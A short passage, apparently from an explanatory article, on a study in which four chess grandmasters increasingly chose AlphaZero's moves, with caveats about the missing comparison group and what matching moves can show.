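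All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had at the beginning, though the size of the gain varied widely. The study had no comparison group of players who practised on other positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's style. Choosing the same move also doesn't show that a grandmaster represents the position as AlphaZero does. The grandmasters could interpret its moves because they already knew a great deal about chess, and a beginner who saw the same moves would probably have learned very little.
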